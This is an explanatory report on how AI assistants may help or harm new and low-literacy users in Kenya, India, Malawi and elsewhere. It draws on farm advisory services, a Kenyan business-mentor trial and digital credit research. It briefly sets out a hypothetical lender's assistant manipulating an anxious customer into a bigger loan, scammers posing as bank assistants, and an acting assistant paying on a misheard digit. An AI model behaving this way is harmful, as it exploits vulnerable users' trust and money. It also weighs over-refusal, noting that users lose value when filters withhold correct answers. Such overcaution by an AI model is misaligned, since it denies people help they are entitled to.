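# Safety risks of AI assistants for first-time and low-literacy internet users

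## Who the new users are and how an AI assistant can harm them

An AI assistant is a conversational system built on a language model, the kind of program behind ChatGPT. People type or speak to it to get an answer or complete a task. An acting assistant can also carry out steps itself, such as making a payment or changing an account. Both kinds now reach people who recently came online or who read with difficulty, often through a messaging app or an ordinary phone call. These users' safety depends on how often the assistant makes mistakes, whether they notice a mistake, what it costs them and whether anybody returns the money.

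### Reading, digital skill and financial literacy

A novice user is someone who is in their first years online or who has difficulty reading, using devices or understanding financial terms. This definition covers people who have little in common. A retired teacher with her first smartphone reads well but may not know that a link can open a fake copy of her bank's page. A market trader who left school at ten may have sent money by phone every day for years.

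Reading ability, digital skill and financial literacy are separate abilities. Reading ability means understanding written text in a given language and script. Digital skill means being able to use devices and services, including for small tasks like changing a password. Financial literacy means understanding fees, interest and the terms of a contract. Researchers often measure one of these abilities and draw conclusions about another, which is risky because some people have one without another.

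In Kenya, experience with financial services and experience online do not always go together. In FSD Kenya's *FinAccess 2024* (2025), an analysis of a national household survey, 26 percent of adults fall into a group that uses financial accounts daily or weekly and pays digitally, yet owns no smartphone and has little access to the internet. Most people in this group did not finish secondary school. Among adults with no account in their own name, by contrast, 14 percent own a smartphone and use the internet at least monthly.

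Reading ability also depends on the script. *The Global Findex Database 2025* (Klapper, Singer and colleagues, 2025), the World Bank's survey of how adults use phones and money, found that women in South Asia are less likely than men to be able to read a text message in the Latin alphabet. Basic phones may offer no other script. A woman who reads Hindi comfortably in its own script can therefore fail to understand a Hindi message in Latin letters on her phone, and a census would still count her as literate.

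Some inexperience passes quickly. Klapper and colleagues point to an experiment in Bangladesh in which women garment workers who were paid into their first account soon learned to use it competently. Difficulty with reading is likely to last longer, so first-time users and low-literacy users may need different protection.

### How many people this concerns

The International Telecommunication Union (ITU), the United Nations agency for digital technologies, estimates that 6.3 billion people, or 76 percent of the world's population, use the internet in 2026. The 2025 figure was 6.1 billion, which implies about 200 million more users in a year. ITU (2026) estimates that 2 billion people are still offline. In high-income countries, 93 percent of people use the internet, compared with 32 percent in low-income countries. The share is 82 percent in cities and 63 percent in rural areas. Most of the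 people who have yet to come online are therefore likely to be poorer and more rural than current users.

Many Kenyan adults have only recently become regular internet users. The share who go online at least monthly rose from 33 percent in 2021 to 50 percent in 2024, according to FSD Kenya, a net increase of about one adult in six.

The number of people who own a phone but need help using it is harder to establish, because the large surveys measure it only indirectly. The closest figure in the Findex survey comes from adults without a bank account, 33 to 59 percent of whom, depending on the region, said they would need help to use one. The question was about bank accounts rather than phones, and interviewers did not ask it in Sub-Saharan Africa. In three regions, including South Asia, women were at least 19 percentage points more likely than men to say they would need help.

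Many people who own a phone may have limited skill in using it. Klapper and colleagues report that 56 percent of mobile phone owners in low- and middle-income countries both send and receive text messages, although some of the rest may prefer to call. In most countries, between 15 and 30 percent of owners whose phone has a password cannot change it. The survey did not cover the reasons. A shopkeeper or relative may have set up the phone, or somebody else may control the password. Skills are uneven even among people who are online, and communication skills are the strongest in ITU's figures for 2025. Sending voice messages is good preparation for talking to an assistant, but it does little to prepare people to judge the answers.

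### How assistants reach them

*Building AI-based advisory services for smallholder farmers* (Collis, Kinyua and colleagues, 2026) describes five farm advice services that groups of charities, companies and research institutes built in Kenya and the Indian state of Bihar with Gates Foundation funding. The most common design served smartphone owners through WhatsApp or an app and everyone else through a phone line. The phone line builds on interactive voice response, a recorded service that callers navigate by pressing keys. It works on any phone and requires no reading. Adding a language model lets callers ask questions aloud instead of working through a menu.

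These services are somewhat past the prototype stage. Digital Green, a non-profit, offers one of the five to farmers as FarmerChat, and a subsidiary of Safaricom, the Kenyan telecom company, helped build another on WhatsApp. Similar work is under way with farmers in the Indian state of Odisha and in Rwanda. As of January 2026, the partners were still preparing rigorous evaluations of whether the advice raises yields or incomes.

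General-purpose assistants reach users through some of the same channels, on terms that companies change at short notice. Meta, which owns WhatsApp, has put its own assistant inside the app. In October 2025 it changed its rules for business accounts to exclude other companies' general-purpose assistants from January 2026, while still allowing narrower services such as customer support. Competition authorities in Italy and the European Union have contested the change. The Indian telecom company Airtel offered its customers a free year of Perplexity, an AI search assistant, from July 2025, and its rival Jio announced eighteen free months of Google's Gemini that October. The first of Airtel's free years ended in July 2026. These offers require a smartphone and a data plan, so they probably reach fewer novice users than a phone line does.

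### Shared phones and spoken questions

Official statistics suggest that many people in India, especially women, use phones they don't own, whereas safety advice for assistants tends to assume one person with one private screen. The government's telecom survey of early 2025 found that 96.8 percent of rural people aged 15 to 29 had used a mobile phone in the previous three months (Ministry of Statistics and Programme Implementation, *Results of Comprehensive Modular Survey*, 2025). *Why India needs to urgently address gender gap in digital skills* (Tewari, 2025) cites the same survey to show that about nine in ten men and four in five women aged 15 and over use a phone, but 84 percent of men and only 56 percent of women own one. The version of the article in The News Minute reports that 43 percent of rural women aged 15 to 29 have no phone and depend on relatives' devices.

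When someone borrows a phone, the owner keeps the record of the conversation. If a young woman asks about contraception or a debt, her husband or brother may read the exchange later, and an assistant that adapts to "the user" may be adapting to a whole household. Even phone owners can face restrictions, and 19 percent of those in low- and middle-income countries told Findex interviewers that someone else sets rules for when and how they use their phone. Some of these rules come from a relative's kindness and some from coercion, but the survey cannot distinguish the two. FSD Kenya found that 37 percent of Kenyan adults without their own account use someone else's.

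Speech brings its own difficulties. Collis and colleagues follow an imagined bean farmer in Embu County, Kenya, who rings the service and asks in Swahili when she should plant. One model transcribes her speech, and another translates the text into English. The system classifies the question as one about beans that needs a weather forecast, fetches the forecast, and passes everything to a language model, which finds the relevant planting advice in a store of documents and writes a reply. A translation model turns the reply into Swahili, a speech model reads it out, and she hears it five to eight seconds after asking.

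Any of these steps can introduce a mistake. Suppose, for illustration, that six steps each preserve the meaning 97 times in 100 and fail independently. Only about 83 questions in 100 would then come through intact. Unlike someone typing on a screen, a caller can't see what the system took the question to be, and advice about the wrong crop can sound as sensible as advice about the right one. Telephone replies must also be short, which leaves less room for conditions and exceptions. Speech that mixes languages, languages with little digital text, and languages that people spell in several ways all make mistakes more likely.

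Collis and colleagues cite figures showing that India has fewer than one public farm adviser for every 750 farmers and Kenya fewer than one for every 1,000. This shortage is the best argument for offering the service, but it also means that nobody with more expertise will check most of the answers. Farmers told interviewers that they often pass the advice on to their peers, who may catch an error or may follow it themselves, for example by planting in the wrong week.

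Even a correct answer can be hard to understand. In a survey of more than 800 users of the five services, 33 percent said the information was not easy to understand, and those with less schooling were more likely to say so. The share is probably larger among novice users, because 30 percent of the respondents had a university, polytechnic or other higher qualification, well above the norm for small farmers.

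### The failures

Five kinds of failure matter here. They overlap, and a single incident can involve several.

An answer is wrong if it is false, leaves out something essential, or does not fit the asker's situation. The error may come from the model's knowledge or, as with the bean farmer, from how the system interpreted the question. By this definition, advice to buy a fungicide that no shop in the district stocks is wrong even if an agronomist would approve it.

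Overreliance means acting on an assistant's wrong answer because one trusts the assistant more than it deserves. A farmer who follows an assistant that is nearly always right about planting dates is behaving reasonably. She overrelies if she places the same trust in its less reliable advice, such as how to treat a child's fever. Confident phrasing and a fluent voice in the user's own language can add to this excess trust.

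Manipulation means steering a person's choice by deceiving them, pressuring them or exploiting a weakness, instead of by giving them reasons. It does not require false statements. For example, a lender's assistant could detect that a customer is anxious about school fees and use that moment to push a larger loan, while quoting only accurate figures.

Scammers can use a language model to write messages or hold conversations with victims, and they can pose as an assistant, such as one that supposedly belongs to a bank. They used the same techniques before language models existed. In Uganda, the research organisation Innovations for Poverty Action (IPA) interviewed victims of fraud on mobile money, which are electronic wallets tied to phone numbers. According to IPA's *How Interactive Storytelling is Protecting Ugandans from Mobile Money Fraud*, fraudsters commonly create false urgency, discourage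 reflection and keep the victim from consulting anyone else. People who are used to taking instructions from a patient voice on the phone may find it harder to recognise a dishonest one.

Only assistants that act on a user's behalf can take wrong actions, such as paying the wrong person, accepting a loan the user only asked about, or changing a setting that locks her out. People also make such mistakes without an assistant. According to Klapper and colleagues, nearly a quarter of mobile money account owners in Sub-Saharan Africa have sent money to the wrong recipient at least once. An assistant might prevent many of these errors by reading the name and number back before paying, but it would add to them if it misheard a digit and paid immediately.

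### Expected harm as a product

Error rates are the usual way to compare assistants, and for this subject they leave out too much. A better measure multiplies four quantities:

expected harm = chance of meeting the failure × chance of acting on it × size of the loss × share of the loss not recovered

Take two invented users who put the same kind of money question to the same assistant. Every number in the table is made up.

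| | Experienced user | Novice user |
|---|---|---|
| Chance that the answer is wrong | 5% | 5% |
| Chance of acting on a wrong answer | 20% | 60% |
| Loss if the user acts | $40 | $40 |
| Share of the loss not recovered | 50% | 75% |
| Expected harm per question | $0.20 | $0.90 |

The assistant treats both users alike, but the novice's expected loss is four and a half times as large. If she earns $100 a month and he earns $400, it is eighteen times as large relative to income. Halving the error rate would halve the harm to each of them and leave the ratio unchanged. To reduce her expected loss to his $0.20 through accuracy alone, the developer would have to cut the error rate on her questions from 5 percent to about 1.1 percent. A check that made her as cautious as he is would reduce her expected loss to $0.30, and complaint handling as good as his would then reduce it to $0.20.

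Only data can show whether real novice users resemble the invented one, and some differences could lower their risk. People with little money cannot always act on advice, good or bad. Collis and colleagues report that half of the farmers who had not applied the services' advice gave a lack of supplies or cash as the reason. Novice users may also ask fewer questions. If the invented novice asks two questions for every nine he asks, their expected yearly losses are equal.

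The last factor, access to redress, is the easiest to overlook. About half of the African mobile money users who sent money to a wrong number got it back, but in Central Africa only about a third did. IPA's *Kenya 2025 Financial Consumer Protection Survey* (2026) found that 68 percent of those who sought redress were satisfied with the most recent outcome. That figure leaves out everyone who never complained, including people who did not know that a complaint line existed.

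Each factor in the formula has to be measured on the cases that remain after the previous one is applied. If the errors that users fail to notice are also the ones that cause the largest losses, multiplying overall averages will understate the harm. When an assistant takes actions itself, the second factor is close to one unless it stops to ask, because it acts without waiting for the user. The formula also counts only losses, so it cannot show whether someone is better off with an assistant than without one. For illness or a missed government benefit, the loss needs some unit other than dollars.

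### Why mobile money and digital credit serve as evidence

Few researchers have measured these four quantities together for assistants and novice users, but economists have spent years studying two earlier technologies that reached many of the same people on the same phones. One is mobile money. A customer gives cash to an agent, often a shopkeeper, who moves the same amount from his own electronic balance into her wallet. To pay someone, she opens a menu on her phone and enters the recipient's number, the amount and a secret code. The recipient can spend the balance or collect cash from another agent. About 40 percent of adults in Sub-Saharan Africa have a mobile money wallet, and opening one there typically requires an identity document, a phone and a SIM card registered in one's own name. In Kenya, 52.6 percent now use mobile money daily, up from 23.6 percent in 2021, according to AFI's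 *Financial inclusion at record high in Kenya, Central Bank survey reveals* (2024).

Digital credit runs on this system. A customer requests a small loan on her phone, and software approves or rejects it within minutes, typically based on her record of calls and payments. If the loan is approved, the money arrives in her wallet and repayment is due after a few weeks. No loan officer explains the terms. The Eastleigh Voice's *Mobile money fuels 114 per cent surge in financial inclusion in Kenya* reports from the Findex data that 32 percent of Kenyan adults borrowed from their mobile money provider in 2024. These borrowers made quick decisions alone, on small screens, dealing with a distant company that knew more than they did. Users of an AI assistant will often be in the same position.

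The parallel is limited because a loan menu offers everyone the same few options, while an assistant can explain, answer a follow-up question, or talk someone into something. Kenyans have also had years to learn whom to trust with phone money, longer than anyone has had with an assistant. In IPA's Kenyan survey, 65 percent of respondents fully trust mobile money providers, and 36 percent fully trust mobile lenders. Evidence from experienced mobile money users may therefore understate the risk to people using assistants for the first time. Studies from the early years of phone lending are probably a closer guide.

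## The case that assistants help novice users more than they harm them

Development funders, the organisations that run assistant services and some economists who study technology in poor countries believe that novice users gain more from AI assistants than they lose. They compare the assistant with the help a person would otherwise have. A farmer with diseased beans may do worse with an assistant that is sometimes wrong than with a trained adviser, but if she cannot reach an adviser, she has to guess, ask a neighbour or trust the shopkeeper who sells the pesticide. They argue that an assistant can be wrong fairly often and still be better than those alternatives.

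### The access argument

According to the World Bank's *Can AI give small scale producers the right advice?*, generative AI "directly addresses challenges of digital literacy, language limitations, and relevance" because farmers can speak to it in their everyday language. The Bank cites Kisan e-Mitra, the Indian government's voice assistant, which has handled more than 8.2 million questions from farmers about subsidies and welfare payments. The Bank describes these queries as resolved, but the count doesn't measure how many farmers got their money. Digital Green's *Cultivating the Future* (2026) reports that FarmerChat has more than a million users across India, Kenya, Ethiopia, Nigeria and Brazil.

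Survey evidence from Kenya suggests that many of these users had nothing comparable before. 60 Decibels' *Digital Green Farmer.Chat Study* (2025) surveyed 450 randomly selected FarmerChat users by phone. Of these, 83 percent said they had never had access to a similar service, and 87 percent said they could not easily find a good alternative.

But they did have people to ask. When asked which sources of farming information they trusted, 45 percent named friends, family or neighbours, 33 percent a farm adviser and 25 percent a farm supply dealer. One man said he checks the assistant's recommendations with his supply dealer before applying them. Another was pleased that he no longer goes around asking people for advice, but those people might have caught a mistake.

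Users also lose something when a rule makes an assistant refuse doubtful questions, or when a launch waits another year for tests. These losses are easy to miss because nobody complains about an answer they never received. The invented novice user of the previous section loses an expected $0.90 per question to wrong answers. Suppose that she acts on 60 percent of right answers too, and that each one she acts on is worth $5 to her. A filter that halved the number of wrong answers would save her $45 over 100 questions, but each right answer it withheld would cost her $3 on average. She would gain only if the filter withheld fewer than 15 right answers per 100 questions. If acting on a right answer were worth $1, the filter could withhold up to 75. Excessive caution is therefore a serious worry where good answers are valuable and mistakes cost little, which may be true of planting dates but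 is probably not true of loans.

### Voice and the reading barrier

Supporters expect voice to bring in people who cannot read the answers, and evidence from the five farm services in Kenya and Bihar partly supports this. Collis and colleagues report that WhatsApp worked well because farmers already had it, and encouraged regular use among younger people and those with more digital skill. Telephone lines proved "indispensable" for reaching women and older farmers, who more often lacked a suitable phone or the skill to use one. An organisation that builds only for WhatsApp will therefore miss many of the people funders cite when they argue that assistants widen access.

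Digital Green first offered its service on Telegram, a messaging app that was cheap and easy to build on, and trained farm advisers to help people get started. First-time users often found it awkward to type or record a question and preferred pictures and videos they could tap. The organisation therefore moved to an Android app, which is easier for a beginner to use than an empty message box but requires a smartphone.

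Language also limits who can benefit from voice services. The services ran fairly easily in English, Hindi and Swahili, but speech recognition and translation errors held them back in Gikuyu and Bhojpuri. Some of the people who most need a spoken service still cannot get a good one in the language they speak at home.

Among FarmerChat's Kenyan users, 80 percent named text search as one of the most useful features and only 19 percent named voice search. But the survey reached few people who read with difficulty, so these figures are weak evidence of how much voice matters to them. About 51 percent of respondents had been to university, a polytechnic or the like, and only 13 percent had no more than primary schooling. 60 Decibels concluded that the service was not reaching the farmers with the lowest literacy. Rural 21's *Testing AI advisory services* describes early results from user tests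 by the International Food Policy Research Institute (IFPRI), in which voice was particularly important to farmers with less education. Women and people new to smartphones may need someone to show them the tool before they can use it alone.

### What farmers did with the advice

Satisfaction with the farm services is high. 60 Decibels also surveyed users of the five services in Kenya and Bihar, and Collis and colleagues report the results. The services averaged about 60 on a common measure of whether customers would recommend a product, which runs from -100 to 100. Other digital farm services scored 26 in Kenya and 40 in Bihar. Women gave higher scores than men.

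In its FarmerChat study, 60 Decibels compared what farmers said they had done with what the assistant had advised. Digital Green supplied users' latest questions and the assistant's replies. Interviewers saw only the questions when they asked each farmer what he or she had done next, and 60 Decibels compared the answers with the replies afterward. Two thirds of the farmers reported a concrete action or decision, and 49 percent of actions matched the advice at least in part. Ninety-six percent of respondents said their way of farming had improved.

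That last figure is based on farmers' own judgement, and the survey had no comparison group of similar farmers without the assistant. Another result makes such judgements harder to trust as a sign of safety. Only 10 percent of respondents reported any problem with the service, and first-time users of this kind of service reported fewer problems than experienced users. The researchers suggest that experienced users had something to compare it with. If so, complaints may be rarest among the users least able to recognise a fault.

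In *Kissan-Dost*, Ali, Khan and colleagues (2026) observed users much more closely, though only five of them (two managers and three field workers). They put soil sensors in a commercial sugarcane field and a university vegetable plot in Punjab, Pakistan, and spent 45 days at each site. For the first 15 days, they watched how people farmed. For the next 15, the participants could look up the sensor readings on a dashboard in Urdu. For the last 15, the participants received the same information from an assistant on WhatsApp, as text or voice notes. One worker left midway because of ill health.

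Managers opened the dashboard occasionally, and one worker never opened it because the numbers made no sense to him. Once participants had the assistant, they exchanged messages with it almost daily. One manager postponed irrigation after getting a message that the soil was still moist enough. A worker who described himself as illiterate said the information was clear even to him, which directly supports the access argument.

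The comparison is somewhat biased toward the assistant. Participants always used it last, after they had already spent a month with the researchers and two weeks with the sensor data. It also sent alerts and summaries unprompted, while participants had to open the dashboard themselves. And 15 days is too short to tell whether people used the assistant out of habit or because it was new. Ali and colleagues planned the study as a pilot and did not set out to measure yields.

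One exchange presented as a success shows why people using and liking an assistant is weak evidence that it helps them. The assistant warned the worker at the vegetable plot that his soil was too acidic and suggested lime or neem oil to raise its pH. He could not afford the treatment but called the advice "solid and correct". Lime does make soil less acidic, but neem oil is a pesticide and does not. If the published translation is accurate, half of the suggestion was wrong and the worker did not notice. In separate tests on 99 invented questions, the assistant's answers scored above 90 percent for correctness, but other language models did the scoring and no agronomist checked the answers.

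### A cheaper source than the web

People who are already online could search the web instead of asking an assistant. Björkegren, Choi and colleagues (2025), in *Could AI Leapfrog the Web?*, tested how well web search serves teachers in Sierra Leone. They analysed 40,350 questions that 469 teachers and head teachers sent to an assistant on WhatsApp over 17 months. The assistant ran on GPT-3.5 Turbo, which is now several generations old. About 69 percent of the conversations were requests for facts or explanations, the sort of thing people elsewhere look up in a search engine.

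The researchers then searched Google for a sample of the same questions, using settings that imitated a cheap phone in Freetown. Only 2.2 percent of the results came from Sierra Leonean sites. Loading one result took 2,499 kilobytes of data on average, compared with 0.8 kilobytes for one of the assistant's answers. At local data prices, a thousand web pages cost $2.41 to load, while a thousand answers cost $0.30 in 2024, including the computing. Almost all of the $0.30 is for computing, which the organisation behind the assistant pays for. Teachers pay only for the data, which costs less than a tenth of a cent per thousand answers. The access argument is most convincing here, as long as someone else pays for the computing.

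The answers were also better than the web pages. Björkegren and colleagues recruited 25 teachers from around the world to rate responses without knowing their source. The raters found inaccurate information in 10 percent of the assistant's answers and 31 percent of the web pages. Each web page was picked at random from the top five results. A practised searcher who compared several would therefore have done better, but few people do that on a small screen with a slow connection. The researchers confirmed at least three invented or false statements across 100 of the assistant's answers.

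These teachers were new to searching the web, but they read for their work, 91 percent used WhatsApp daily, and 95 percent said English was a main language at home. Even so, some struggled in pilots to phrase questions the assistant could usefully answer, and all received between one and several hours of training. The few with a bachelor's degree used the assistant more than twice as much as the others, although the difference was not statistically significant. Björkegren and colleagues warn that such tools may be more useful to people with more education, and that a single confident answer can mislead people who have no way to check it. They did not measure whether pupils learned more.

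### The Kenyan trial of a business mentor

A randomised trial can test whether people end up better off with an assistant than without one, which logs and satisfaction surveys cannot do. *The Uneven Impact of Generative AI on Entrepreneurial Performance* (Otis, Clarke and colleagues, 2024) reports such a trial with 640 small business owners in Kenya, recruited through Facebook advertisements. The typical participant was 26 and had been in business for a year. Participants' businesses included selling food or clothing and keeping poultry, and most made a monthly profit of between $15 and $340.

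The researchers randomly assigned 322 business owners to get free use of an AI mentor on WhatsApp and the other 318 to get links to business guides, which almost nobody uses. The mentor ran on GPT-4 and answered each question with three to five suggestions, and the owner could type a number for more detail on one. The researchers warned users that the advice might be wrong and urged them to think carefully about what to adopt. They surveyed all the owners between May and November 2023, three times before the mentor became available and four times in the roughly two months afterwards. They combined weekly and monthly revenue and profit into one index.

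This table combines the effects reported in the published article, *The Uneven Impact of Generative Artificial Intelligence on Entrepreneurial Performance*, with the p-values from Otis and colleagues' online appendix. A p-value is the chance of seeing a difference at least this large if the mentor had no effect. The last column adjusts for the number of tests, because running several makes a fluke more likely.

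| Owners | Effect of access to the mentor | p-value | Adjusted p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | No detectable change | 0.32 | 0.32 |
| Below-median performance before the trial | Nearly 10% worse | Below 0.005 | 0.02 |
| Above-median performance before the trial | Perhaps over 15% better | 0.07 | 0.09 |
| Gap between the two halves | More than 0.20 standard deviations | 0.01 | 0.02 |

This trial provides better evidence for the loss than for the gain, though accounts of it usually give them equal weight. The gain among stronger businesses could be due to chance. The results also rule out an average benefit as large as those in earlier studies of AI help with writing and customer support, where performance rose by about half a standard deviation.

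In a February 2024 draft, Otis and colleagues thought that weaker owners did worse because they asked for help with harder problems, an explanation that still circulates. They later found that both groups asked similar questions and received similar advice, but took up different suggestions. Weaker owners leaned towards generic steps such as advertising and cutting prices, while stronger owners found changes that suited their own business, such as a new detergent for a car wash or another source of power during blackouts. In *How AI Helps the Best and Hurts the Rest*, an article for managers in MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East, the researchers attribute the difference to judgement.

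The evidence for this account is suggestive. Among weaker owners without the mentor, 41 percent mentioned discounts or advertising when they described changes to their business, and access to the mentor raised that share by 12 percentage points. Among stronger owners there was no clear change. But 55 percent of stronger owners without the mentor mentioned discounts or advertising, and their businesses were doing well, so these are not bad moves in themselves. They may have been wrong for the weaker owners' shops, or those shops may have lacked the cash to wait for them to produce returns, which would appear as a loss in two months of surveys. The trial provides convincing evidence that access to the mentor hurt weaker businesses, but less convincing evidence of how it did so.

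The study also doesn't show what happens to people who read with difficulty. The researchers divided owners by business performance, and only 10 percent of the sample had never attended college. Reports of the owners' experience with AI contradict each other. The appendix reports that 36 percent used ChatGPT at least weekly, but the magazine article reports that 80 percent had never used any generative AI. The appendix gives no sign that the effect depended on how often owners had used ChatGPT. If poor judgement about a particular business can turn advice into a loss for college-educated 26-year-olds, it can probably do the same for people with less schooling. That is an inference, though, and their losses could be smaller if they act on less of the advice.

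The age of the model also matters, because current models are far more capable than GPT-4, which OpenAI released in March 2023. A more capable AI mentor might prompt the owner for the shop's margins before suggesting a discount and leave out suggestions that don't fit, though the owner would still have to choose among the rest.

### Why assistance narrows some gaps and widens others

The Kenyan result surprised many people because AI had helped the weakest workers most in several earlier studies. *Verified, not generated* (2026), a paper on AI study materials at a university, offers a way to reconcile these findings. It observes that weaker users catch up when the assistant supplies expertise they lack or does a task it is reliably good at. In one such study, an assistant trained on the conversations of successful customer support staff passed their methods on to newcomers. In another, inexperienced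 online salespeople gained nearly six times as much as experienced ones. Gaps widen, or people do worse, when users must decide for themselves what to accept, as the Kenyan owners had to.

Other experiments fit this pattern, although none involved novice users as defined here. Anand and Idan (2026), in *Generative AI and the Productivity Divide*, had participants teach themselves a technical subject with or without a language model. Those skilled at working with AI gained a great deal, while the others gained little or did worse. Giving participants a map of the concepts to be learned narrowed this gap. *Does generative AI narrow education-based productivity gaps?* (2026) reports that heavy use of AI was associated with good results even among people who put little effort into the task, but those who had stayed engaged did much better when they later worked without it.

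If the explanation is right, the case for assistants is strongest for narrow services that draw on checked material, such as planting advice for a given district, where the organisation has done most of the selecting. It is weakest for general-purpose assistants, the kind telecom companies are giving away, which might offer five ideas about money to someone who cannot tell which is dangerous.

### Whether anyone counted the losses

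Most studies of benefit could not have detected harm. FarmerChat users who reported problems mostly described technical faults, misread photographs and unclear recommendations. A farmer who sprayed the wrong chemical would appear in those figures only if she had traced the damage to the advice. *Teacher Professional Development on WhatsApp and LLMs* (2026) reports that 47 primary school teachers in a pilot in Cameroon rated an assistant on WhatsApp as more usable than an online form and about as easy to learn. These ratings are useful to designers but don't show whether the teachers taught any better. Among these field studies of farmers, teachers and traders, only the Kenyan business trial was designed to detect a net loss, and it found one in half of its sample.

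Researchers can measure consequences on a large scale when they plan for it. *Directional AI Advice* (2026), a medical trial with 179 physicians and nearly 11,700 visits, randomly assigned which patients could consult an AI assistant, then tracked prescriptions and patients' later use of outpatient care. Researchers can use such records to find an unnecessary drug or a missed visit that the patient would never have reported as a problem.

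Similar trials are under way in farming. *Improving smallholder agriculture with generative AI* (AEA RCT Registry) describes a trial of FarmerChat in 600 Kenyan villages that runs until March 2027 and covers farmers' knowledge, adoption of new methods, productivity and income. Abate (2026), in *Leveraging the Transformational Potential of AI to Empower Small-Scale Farmers in Ethiopia*, registered another with more than 2,600 households in 317 villages. In some villages farm advisers learn to use FarmerChat, in others they also introduce it to farmers, and the rest serve as a comparison. This trial could show whether novice users do better when they get the assistant's help through a trained person. *AI Advisory, Risk Communication, and Investment under Uncertainty* (AEA RCT Registry) describes a trial in 240 Nigerian villages that covers trust, yields and spending on fertiliser. Every farmer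 in that trial can use the assistant, so it cannot show what farmers would have done without one.

A higher average income in the Kenyan or Ethiopian villages would considerably strengthen the case for assistants. But it would not show that novice users benefit, because an average gain can hide a loss among the farmers with the least schooling, just as an average effect of roughly zero hid a loss among the weaker shops. To find out whether novices benefit, the researchers would have to report results separately by schooling or reading ability, and enrol enough farmers who cannot read for a meaningful comparison.

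## The case that assistants will repeat the harms of mobile lending

A second view of assistants comes from research on digital credit. Phone lenders also served people whom banks had ignored, and within a decade they had tens of millions of customers. Economists who study consumer protection blame the resulting debt problems more on the loans than on borrowers' ignorance. The money arrives at once, the borrower decides alone, prices are hard to compare, and the lender may earn most from customers who borrow too often or repay late. These economists have written mainly about credit, so applying their view to assistants is an argument by analogy, which holds only as far as assistants share the features that caused the debt problems.

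### A lender that profited from missed deadlines

The clearest example comes from Malawi. *Is Digital Credit Filling a Hole or Digging a Hole?* (Brailovskaya, Dupas and Robinson, 2023) studies Kutchova, a loan that a local bank offers through the mobile money service of the telecom company Airtel. Two thirds of eligible customers could borrow no more than 1,000 kwacha, about $1.40. They paid a 10 percent fee and had 15 days to repay.

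Airtel's published terms listed a late fee of 2.5 percent, but the lender charged 12.5 percent once the deadline had passed and another 10 percent after 15 more days. The phone menu for requesting a loan did not mention late fees, and borrowers first saw the real figure in a text message 22 hours before repayment was due. The researchers discovered it only when they obtained the company's loan records. Withdrawing the loan in cash cost a further 8 percent, so someone who withdrew 1,000 kwacha and repaid more than two weeks late had 920 kwacha to spend and paid back 1,325.

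Borrowers repaid 38 percent of loans in full and on time, 47 percent in full but late, 4 percent in part and 11 percent not at all. A surprisingly large share of those who missed the deadline had enough money in their wallets to pay. The lender then took the money automatically and added the late fee.

By a rough calculation, the lender needed late fees to cover its losses from unpaid loans. On VoxEU, a website where economists summarise their research, the Malawi team reports that borrowers who repaid in full but late paid an average of 27 percent in fees. Out of 100 loans of 1,000 kwacha, the 38 repaid on time would bring in 3,800 kwacha in fees and the 47 repaid late about 12,700. The 11 loans that nobody repaid would cost the lender 11,000 kwacha, and the partly repaid loans would add somewhat to that loss. If late payers had owed only the standard 10 percent, total fees would have been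 8,500 kwacha, which is less than the losses. *The Impact of Digital Credit in Developing Economies* (Robinson, Park and Blumenstock, 2022), a review of eight studies, also attributes Kutchova's profitability to late fees.

Lending can harm borrowers even if nobody intends it to. Brailovskaya and colleagues point out that people who repaid late were the most profitable customers, and that future credit scoring would presumably reflect this. A scoring system that selects for profit would then learn to favour people who repay late.

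Borrowers were ill-informed. Only 29 percent of those surveyed knew the exact fee, about half knew when the loan was due, and fewer than half knew that a late fee existed. But the lender had published the wrong figure, so even a careful reader would have been misinformed. A recorded phone lesson about the loan's terms improved people's knowledge and slightly increased their borrowing.

The size of the loan offered can also affect whether people default. Robinson and colleagues describe an experiment in an East African country in which a lender randomly set customers' limits for tiny loans of phone credit. Doubling the limit raised the probability of default by about 14 percentage points. Because the limits were random, differences in customers' knowledge cannot explain the result.

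### What the loans did for the average borrower

Three good studies have tested whether getting access to digital credit leaves people worse off, and none found that it did. If digital credit is as dangerous as the above suggests, they should have found harm. The figures below come from those studies and from the review by Robinson and colleagues.

| | Nigeria, smartphone app | Kenya, M-Shwari | Malawi, Kutchova |
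|---|---|---|---|
| Comparison | Approval at random | Customers just above and just below the minimum credit score | Customers just above and just below the minimum credit score |
| Typical loan | About $15 at first | A few dollars | About $1.40 |
| Price | 15–22% a month | 7.5% a month | 10% for 15 days |
| Main gain | Well-being up 0.28 standard deviations | 6.3 points fewer cut spending after a shock | 12 points more were satisfied with their finances |
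| Borrowers' average schooling | 14.2 years | 10.8 years | 11.6 years |
| National average schooling | 6.7 years | 6.6 years | 4.7 years |

Only the Nigerian study is a randomised trial. Björkegren, Blumenstock and colleagues (2022), in *Instant Loans Can Lift Subjective Well-Being*, worked with a lender whose app scores applicants using data from their phones. The lender approved half the participants whatever their credit score, and the other half only if they reached the usual minimum. It also set the maximum first loan at random, between about $3 and $36. Loans were due after 28 days.

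The researchers interviewed participants by phone about three months later and analysed 1,618 responses. Automatic approval raised well-being among people the lender would normally have refused, mainly because they reported fewer symptoms of depression. Offering larger first loans had no detectable effect on well-being. Neither treatment significantly changed income, spending, the ability to cope with shocks or women's economic position, and the results rule out large changes in either direction. The journal version, *Welfare Effects of Digital Credit* (2025), has the same findings.

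The gain in well-being is surprisingly large. According to research that Björkegren and colleagues cite, the average cash transfer programme improves mental health by about 0.1 standard deviations, and it gives people much more money than these loans do, with no need to repay it. The researchers suggest that a small sum at a bad moment can relieve a lot of worry. The timing of the interviews may also have increased the measured gain, because borrowers had already benefited from the loans but had not yet repaid 46 percent of the credit they had received.

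The sample may also underrepresent people in trouble with the lender, who could have been less willing to reply. The researchers invited all 46,937 participants by text message, and the analysis covers about 3 percent of them. Weighting kept the two groups comparable in sign-up date, but it cannot supply the views of people who did not reply.

This lender was also fairly lenient, charging no late fee and punishing default only by refusing further loans. Even so, 23 percent of borrowers defaulted at least once within about three months. The default rate per loan looks much safer, at 7 percent, because most people borrowed several times. Yet 94 percent of those surveyed said they did not regret borrowing.

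In Kenya, Tavneet Suri and colleagues studied M-Shwari, a digital credit service that Safaricom and a commercial bank launched in 2012. Customers needed a minimum credit score to borrow. People just above and just below the minimum should be similar, so later differences between them probably come from access to loans. IPA's *The Impact of Digital Credit on Kenyan Households' Resilience to Financial Shocks* reports that, after about 18 months, eligible customers coped better with setbacks such as injury or a lost job and spent more on education, but did not build up more savings or productive assets.

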